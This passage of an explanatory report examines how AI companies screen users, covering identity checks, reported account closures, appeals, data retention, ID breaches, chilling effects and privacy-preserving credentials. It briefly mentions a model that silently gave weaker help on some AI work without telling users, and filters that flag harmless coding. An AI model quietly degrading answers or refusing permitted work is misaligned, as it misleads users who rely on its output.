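The filter Anthropic added after the June export order blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, programmers put up with more false alarms for very little extra safety.

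### Researchers without an institution

Companies that offer trusted access rely heavily on employers to vouch for people, so an honest person without an employer may have no way to prove good intent. Anthropic lists bug bounties, which many people do on their own, among the high-risk work that Fable blocks. It accepts individuals for defensive access, but its more permissive tiers are for organizations.

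Biologists have fewer options. Fable still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* directs affected researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which, like OpenAI's biology program, is for organizations. A retired virologist or a scientist between jobs would therefore be refused the most capable model even if the company were certain of their good intentions. They could still get help from Opus 5, which has lighter biology filters.

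Anthropic also says it considers "account trust signals" to reduce mistakes, but it doesn't say what they are. If the signals include a long history as a customer, they will help established users more than newcomers.

Identity checks can be harder to pass in poorer countries. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, most of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. None of them could pass a check that requires a physical government ID. Professional credentials are also expensive. The OSCP, a well-known penetration testing certificate, costs more than $1,500 with its course, more than many people earn in a year.

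Selfie checks may also wrongly stop some groups more often than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that face-matching software more often failed to recognize people born in Africa and the Caribbean in border-crossing photos. The software has improved since then, but no AI company publishes how often honest users fail its checks in each country.

### Closures after a Russian passport

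In October 2026, people wrote on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Meduza reports that Anthropic closed his account immediately after he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for a subscription.

Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. One published a letter saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" that violated the usage policy, and that staff had confirmed this. The letter didn't say what the violation was. Another user appealed without success.

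Anthropic has confirmed that it checks some users' identities. Its published rules exclude people in Russia but don't mention citizenship. By October 30, the company hadn't commented on the complaints or confirmed that nationality played any part. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) adds that nobody had independently verified the letter or established that nationality alone caused the closures.

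Anthropic may treat a Russian passport as evidence that someone lives in Russia unless they can show a residence permit for another country. That would fit the reports, but so would other explanations. Someone who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Georgia may have broken the rule against creating accounts in unsupported countries. Some accounts may also have looked suspicious already, which could be why Anthropic asked for ID. The reports may also leave out Russians who passed, since they had little reason to post about it.

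Some people with Chinese passports passed verification, although Claude isn't available in China either, so Anthropic doesn't seem to reject every passport from an unsupported country. It could largely settle whether it closes accounts because of the passport itself by publishing how often it closes them after verification, by passport, among users in the same supported country. If it does, it is relying on a very weak signal of intent, as the government did when it ordered the company to cut off foreigners.

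### When banks drop whole groups

Banks often avoid a risky group instead of assessing its members, a practice known as de-risking. Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from a small charity that sends money to Syria, and would have to spend $1,000 a year to check the charity's transfers properly. The bank would lose $700 a year even if every check showed that the charity was honest, so it has a reason to close the account without accusing the charity of wrongdoing.

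A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, which represents US nonprofits, found that about two-thirds of those working abroad had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37%, but account closures affected only about 6%. Money-transfer firms, which many migrants use to send wages home, lost access to banks more often. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of these firms and 45% of their agents could no longer get banking services. The survey covered only about 80 firms, and some of those that lost accounts may have had poor controls.

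Errors in official records have also led banks to wrongly refuse accounts to migrants. In 2016 British inspectors examined the cases of 169 people whom banks had refused accounts because they were on a government list of people with no right to be in the country. About a tenth should not have been on the list.

AI companies have a similar incentive. A $20 monthly subscription doesn't cover an hour of a skilled investigator's time, so it is cheaper to refuse everyone with a certain kind of document or employer than to find out who is honest. The incentive is weaker when the company can switch people to another model, because that keeps them as customers.

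### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with some work on advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reports. After complaints, the company apologized and promised to make the limits visible. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. A hidden limit can do more damage than a refusal, because the user may rely on an answer without knowing that the company weakened it.

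Explaining a decision helps honest users correct it but can also help offenders avoid detection. If Anthropic told the man in New Zealand that it believed he lived in Russia, he could send his visa and a lease. But a poisoner who learned which questions had raised suspicion could leave them out next time. A company can reduce this conflict by naming the rule and the evidence that would reverse the decision, while keeping its detection signals secret. It has little to hide in age and location cases, since the rules are public. Suspected weapons work is harder to handle because even naming the suspicion warns the user.

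British courts have a partial solution for secret evidence in national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the evidence and argues for the person it is used against, but generally can't discuss it with them afterward. An AI company could similarly let an independent reviewer see the full file. Reviewing every blocked question this way would be too expensive, but it would be reasonable when a scientist loses access because of suspected weapons work.

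Measures against people who probe the filters can also hurt honest users. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some biology requests even if the filter blocks them before Claude answers. A student whose harmless question triggers that filter may therefore pay without getting an answer.

Bank customers in Britain have stronger rights than users of AI services. For contracts made since April 28, 2026, British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific reason before closing an account. Exceptions cover suspected serious crime and cases where the law forbids an explanation, such as when it would reveal a suspicious activity report. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and if they accept its decision, the bank must comply. The table compares these rules with Anthropic's procedures.

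| | Flagged Fable request | Closed Claude account | Closed British bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Immediate | After the closure, in the reported cases | Usually 90 days before |
| Reason | General topic | "Usage Policy," in the published letter | Specific, with exceptions for crime |
| First complaint | Feedback form | Appeal to Anthropic | Complaint to the bank |
| Binding outside decision without going to court | No | No | Yes, if the customer accepts it |

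OpenAI hears appeals against bans, but it can't yet undo its blocks on individual users of other companies' software. Bank customers generally have weaker rights in the US than in Britain, and US banks can often close an account without explaining why.

Anthropic could afford to review appeals carefully. Spending half an hour on each of the 52,000 appeals from the second half of 2025 would take about 26 full-time employees, and spending two hours on each would take about 100. But reviewers need new evidence, because someone who sees only the signals that led to the ban will probably reach the same conclusion. They should also know what the user does for a living and be able to ask questions.

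An appeal is least useful after a mistaken police report, because the user may not learn about the report until an officer arrives. The company therefore has to review a case most carefully before reporting it. It also needs a way to hear back from the police, so that it can restore the account of anyone they clear.

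## What does screening cost in privacy?

Honest users lose privacy to screening even if no filter ever blocks them, because a company has to collect information about everyone to find a few offenders. Its records can include ID documents, face photos, job details, stored conversations and links between accounts, and employees sometimes read the chats.

### What Anthropic collects and keeps

Besides an ID and a selfie, Anthropic's identity checks can collect a facial geometry template, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The template is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. Persona holds the images for a period that Anthropic sets, but Anthropic's help page doesn't say how long that is. Anthropic staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says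 it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but the contract also lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Anthropic sets more specific limits for conversations, for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses that use the Fable and Mythos models in *Covered Models*.

| What Anthropic keeps | How long |
|---|---|
| A consumer's chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
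| A chat the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to five years, in de-identified form |
| A chat that safety systems flag as a violation | Up to two years |
| The safety scores for that chat | Up to seven years |
| A business's exchanges with a Fable or Mythos model | 30 days by default, longer for safety investigations or legal duties |

The 30-day rule began in June 2026 with Fable 5. It affected organizations with zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored none of their conversations. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises these organizations that no employee can read their stored chats by default. If an automated system flags a chat, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

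Deleting conversations after 30 days limits the evidence available to a monitor. In the earlier example, it took 11 suspicious sessions to make malice more likely than not. A user with one such session a week would have only four in the 30-day window, which puts the odds of malice at about 1 to 1,200. A running score could preserve most of the evidence from deleted conversations, but a reviewer couldn't read the conversations behind it.

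### Stolen identity records

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on September 1 that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million driver's licenses from the United States and Canada. It also listed over 10 million identification cards and at least 579,000 medical cards. These are the sellers' figures, and some people may appear more than once. The journalist Brian Krebs, whose own license was among the scans, searched for the licenses of friends and relatives with their permission. He found nine, and all nine people had traveled on or near the dates stamped on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz.

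The evidence pointed to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for businesses such as car rental firms and marijuana dispensaries. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, reports that the company confirmed a breach in a notice dated September 4 but didn't say how many people it affected. The notice included an instruction that kept it out of search engines.

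An appeals process can create a store of IDs too. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The Record reports that a contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, but Discord called their numbers false and part of an extortion attempt.

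Persona had a less serious problem in February 2026, when researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files on the open internet (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). The files were website code and listed 269 checks that Persona can run, such as comparing a face with watchlists or searching for news that links someone to terrorism. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the code already sits on every user's device and that each client chooses which checks it needs. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Persona's security is poor, but it shows how much information a verification company can add to a name and a photo.

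Deleting records quickly reduces what a thief can take in a single break-in. If a company has a 1% chance of a breach each year (an invented figure), a record it keeps for 30 days has about a 0.08% chance of exposure, compared with 6.8% for one it keeps for seven years. But the people behind Nexus said they had been copying new records for over a year. If a thief stays that long, deleting records after 30 days protects only people whose records were deleted before the break-in.

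Leaking a person's legal identity together with their intimate conversations can do more harm than leaking either alone. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave her violent husband without his finding out. If the chat leaks without her name, he can't easily tell it's hers, and if only her driver's license leaks, he learns little he didn't already know. But if both leak and can be matched, he can search for her name and read the plan.

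Leaving the images with Persona gives Anthropic's users some protection, since a thief who breaks into one company gets either the images or the account data, but not both. But something has to link each verification record to an account, and a court order or a dishonest employee might expose both. Verification adds the most risk for someone who deliberately signed up with a throwaway email address, and less for most paying customers, who have already given Anthropic a name and a card number.

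### Questions people stop asking

A false-positive rate doesn't count people who decide not to ask. The best-known evidence about them comes from comparing what people looked up before and after June 2013, when documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a US program that collected data from internet companies.

The legal scholar Jon Penney studied Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose 48 English-language articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb," and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell from 2,775,709 before the revelations to 2,249,095 after, or about 19%. Because views might have been falling anyway, he also fitted a model with separate trend lines for the two periods:

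views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since + error

Here β₁ is the trend before June 2013, β₂ is the sudden change at that point, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterward. The estimated sudden drop was 995,085 views, over 30% of the total for May 2013, and the trend did not change significantly.

Wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014 distorted that result. The article on Hamas drew about 0.9 million and 1.2 million views in those months, compared with an average of 72,000 in other months. Without that article, the sudden drop was about 24%, and a rise of 41,421 views a month became a fall of 26,092. Penney takes this fall as a sign of a lasting effect. The sudden drop is stronger evidence because it appears with or without the article, while the change in trend depends on leaving it out.

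The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care taken in Penney's study but points out that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. Because that move was gradual, it could explain a falling trend better than a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is harder to dismiss, since it may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations. Penney compared the articles with other Wikipedia traffic, but he had no true control group because online surveillance could affect anyone.

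*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. People rated whether each term could get a searcher into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says US searches for the terms that seemed likely to interest the government fell by about 5%. StatsChat's *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014) describes this as a small but definite change, and calls it "a wild exaggeration" to say, as some people did on Twitter, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Google Trends gives an index instead of a count, so the 5% can't be converted into a number of searches.

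Even if monitoring deterred only 5% of people with sensitive questions, the harm could be large. In the example with 100 million users, if one in ten would ask something sensitive, 500,000 people would be deterred, five times as many as the screen flagged by mistake. Each would usually be harmed less than someone who loses an account, but a person who doesn't ask about a symptom could be seriously harmed.

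Those two studies concern a government spying scandal, and people may react differently to monitoring by a company. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a field experiment on a representative sample and found that digital surveillance in general caused people to censor themselves. They found no evidence that the effect differed between demographic groups.

There is less research on AI users. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts about mental health, found people who worried that developers could read their conversations. Some disguised their questions, for example by posing as a therapist and describing their own problems as a patient's. This makes intent screening harder, because people without malicious intent also lie about who they are and why they're asking.

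Many people tell chatbots their secrets anyway. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. According to CyberInsider, DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 US adults in June 2026 and sells a private alternative to ordinary chatbots. The survey doesn't measure how many questions people kept to themselves. A high rate of disclosure also makes a leak worse, because more secrets are exposed.

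### Proving a fact without giving a name

In *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, McConvey (2026) argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for digital credentials that protect privacy. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the basic idea in the 1980s. An AI company could use such credentials, for example, to answer certain virology questions only for people who work in licensed laboratories.

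A biosafety regulator checks a microbiologist's identity and job, then puts a digitally signed statement of these facts on her phone. When she asks a question, the AI company sends the phone a condition, such as "works in a licensed laboratory." The phone sends back a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a signed statement meeting the condition without revealing anything else in it. The company checks the proof against the regulator's public key. In the strongest designs, the phone makes a fresh proof each time, and even the regulator and the company together can't work out who sent it.

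If a user presents an anonymous credential instead of her name, the company can still check her age, country of residence and professional status. Without her name, it can't search for news about her or tell the police who asked. It also can't effectively ban her, because she can return with a new proof that looks like anyone else's. But if only three people hold the credential, the company can narrow her identity to those three, and her questions may reveal which one she is.

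A one-person-one-account token makes bans work again. The issuer checks that a person doesn't already have a token, and the person's phone creates a secret number that the issuer never sees. For each company, the phone then computes

label = F(secret, company's name)

F always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can feasibly run it backward to find the secret. The phone also proves that the label comes from a valid token. The user therefore has one label at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI. If Anthropic bans the label, the user can't open a second account there, even though Anthropic never learns their name. In the earlier example, limiting a user to one identity instead of four cut the chance of finishing a project undetected from 65% to 5%.

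A company could also still monitor a user over many months, because all of that user's requests carry the same label. But it couldn't refer users to the police by name, and companies couldn't easily share ban lists because their labels don't match. People could also sell or lend their tokens. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, who called these tokens "personhood credentials" in 2024, wanted several competing issuers so that no single government or company would control access. Having several issuers would protect users from a bad one, but it would also let each person collect several tokens.

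Cryptographers showed in 2007 that a service can ban people without linking their visits. Each visit leaves a ticket, and on the next visit the user proves that none of the tickets on the ban list is theirs. This gives more privacy than a fixed label, but the company can't monitor users across sessions, and the proof takes longer as the list grows.

AI companies have barely begun to use digital ID proofs. Anthropic, for example, doesn't accept digital IDs. European Union countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which could make such proofs much easier to request. However, cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned design would let services link a person's visits.

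### Finding patterns without reading chats

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, analyzes conversations in bulk. A model summarizes each chat, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them. In a test on artificial chats with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

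Clio is good for learning what kinds of misuse are common and where filters make mistakes. It can't find a lone poisoner, because its privacy rule removes any group with only one person in it. Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines, but banning a network requires tracing the group back to its accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs a less private version that can identify offenders, and only a few employees can see its results.

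Newer systems for businesses still monitor conversations but leave the customer in control of the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews one such system, Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can use these to decide on enforcement, but its staff do not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

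Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce starting in fall 2026. Anthropic's system sends alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Until it's ready, eligible businesses can use Fable models with zero retention.

Both systems can still detect misuse over time, but the AI company's investigators can no longer read the evidence and form their own view. That is a small loss when a hacker has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to catch the hacker and knows its own business best. But if the customer is a shell company that exists to misuse the model, the loss is serious because the alert would go to the offender.

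Neither system covers consumers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system is for eligible enterprise and API customers and does not change the settings of ChatGPT's consumer plans. Consumers who discuss their marriages and illnesses with a chatbot therefore have weaker protection from the company's staff than an enterprise customer such as a bank does.

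### The argument over monitoring

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have long opposed identity requirements online, arguing that the requirements deter people from speaking and reading anonymously, shut out people without documents, and create stores of data that attract thieves and governments. They also expect the checks to be put to more uses over time. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) argues that checks introduced to establish age always end up establishing identity.

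Anthropic defends its monitoring by arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests and accounts. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called the rule "essential." Monitoring can also protect customers, for example by revealing that someone has stolen a customer's key. A company that can't look for patterns may have to block more requests from everyone.

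OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in September 2025 that conversations with an AI deserve protection like those with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for serious misuse such as threats to someone's life. Therapists in many US states have a comparable exception when a patient threatens an identifiable person. But an AI company scans every user's conversations to find such threats, whereas a therapist acts on what one patient says.

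Critics object most strongly to verifying users' names, while Anthropic defends keeping a memory of what accounts have done. A company can remember what an account did without knowing who owns it, so the critics' case is strongest against identifying every user and weakest against short-term, automated monitoring of dangerous capabilities. Even without names, though, the company would still hold a record of a user's private thoughts, which may identify the user.

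### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to monitor users if they can justify it. Preventing abuse can be a "legitimate interest" that justifies monitoring, as long as the monitoring is necessary and users' rights don't outweigh that interest. Companies must also keep data no longer than they need to, so a company that kept safety scores for seven years would have to explain why it still needed them.

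Stricter rules cover biometric data used to identify someone, and information about health, religion or political opinions, which many chats contain. A company usually needs explicit consent to process a face template, and that consent may not count as freely given if users who refuse lose their accounts. People also have a right not to face purely automated decisions with serious effects. There are some exceptions, but people then have a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a verification company's risk score.

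The United States has no general federal privacy law. An AI company can generally monitor its own service if it tells users, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Some states have stricter laws. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects face geometry, and people can sue for at least $1,000 if it doesn't.

Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September.

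The US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company can search its own logs and report what it finds. But the limits do apply if the government makes the company search on its behalf. Partly for this reason, US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover but not to look for it. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every chat for signs of a plot, defendants could argue that these were government searches and needed warrants.
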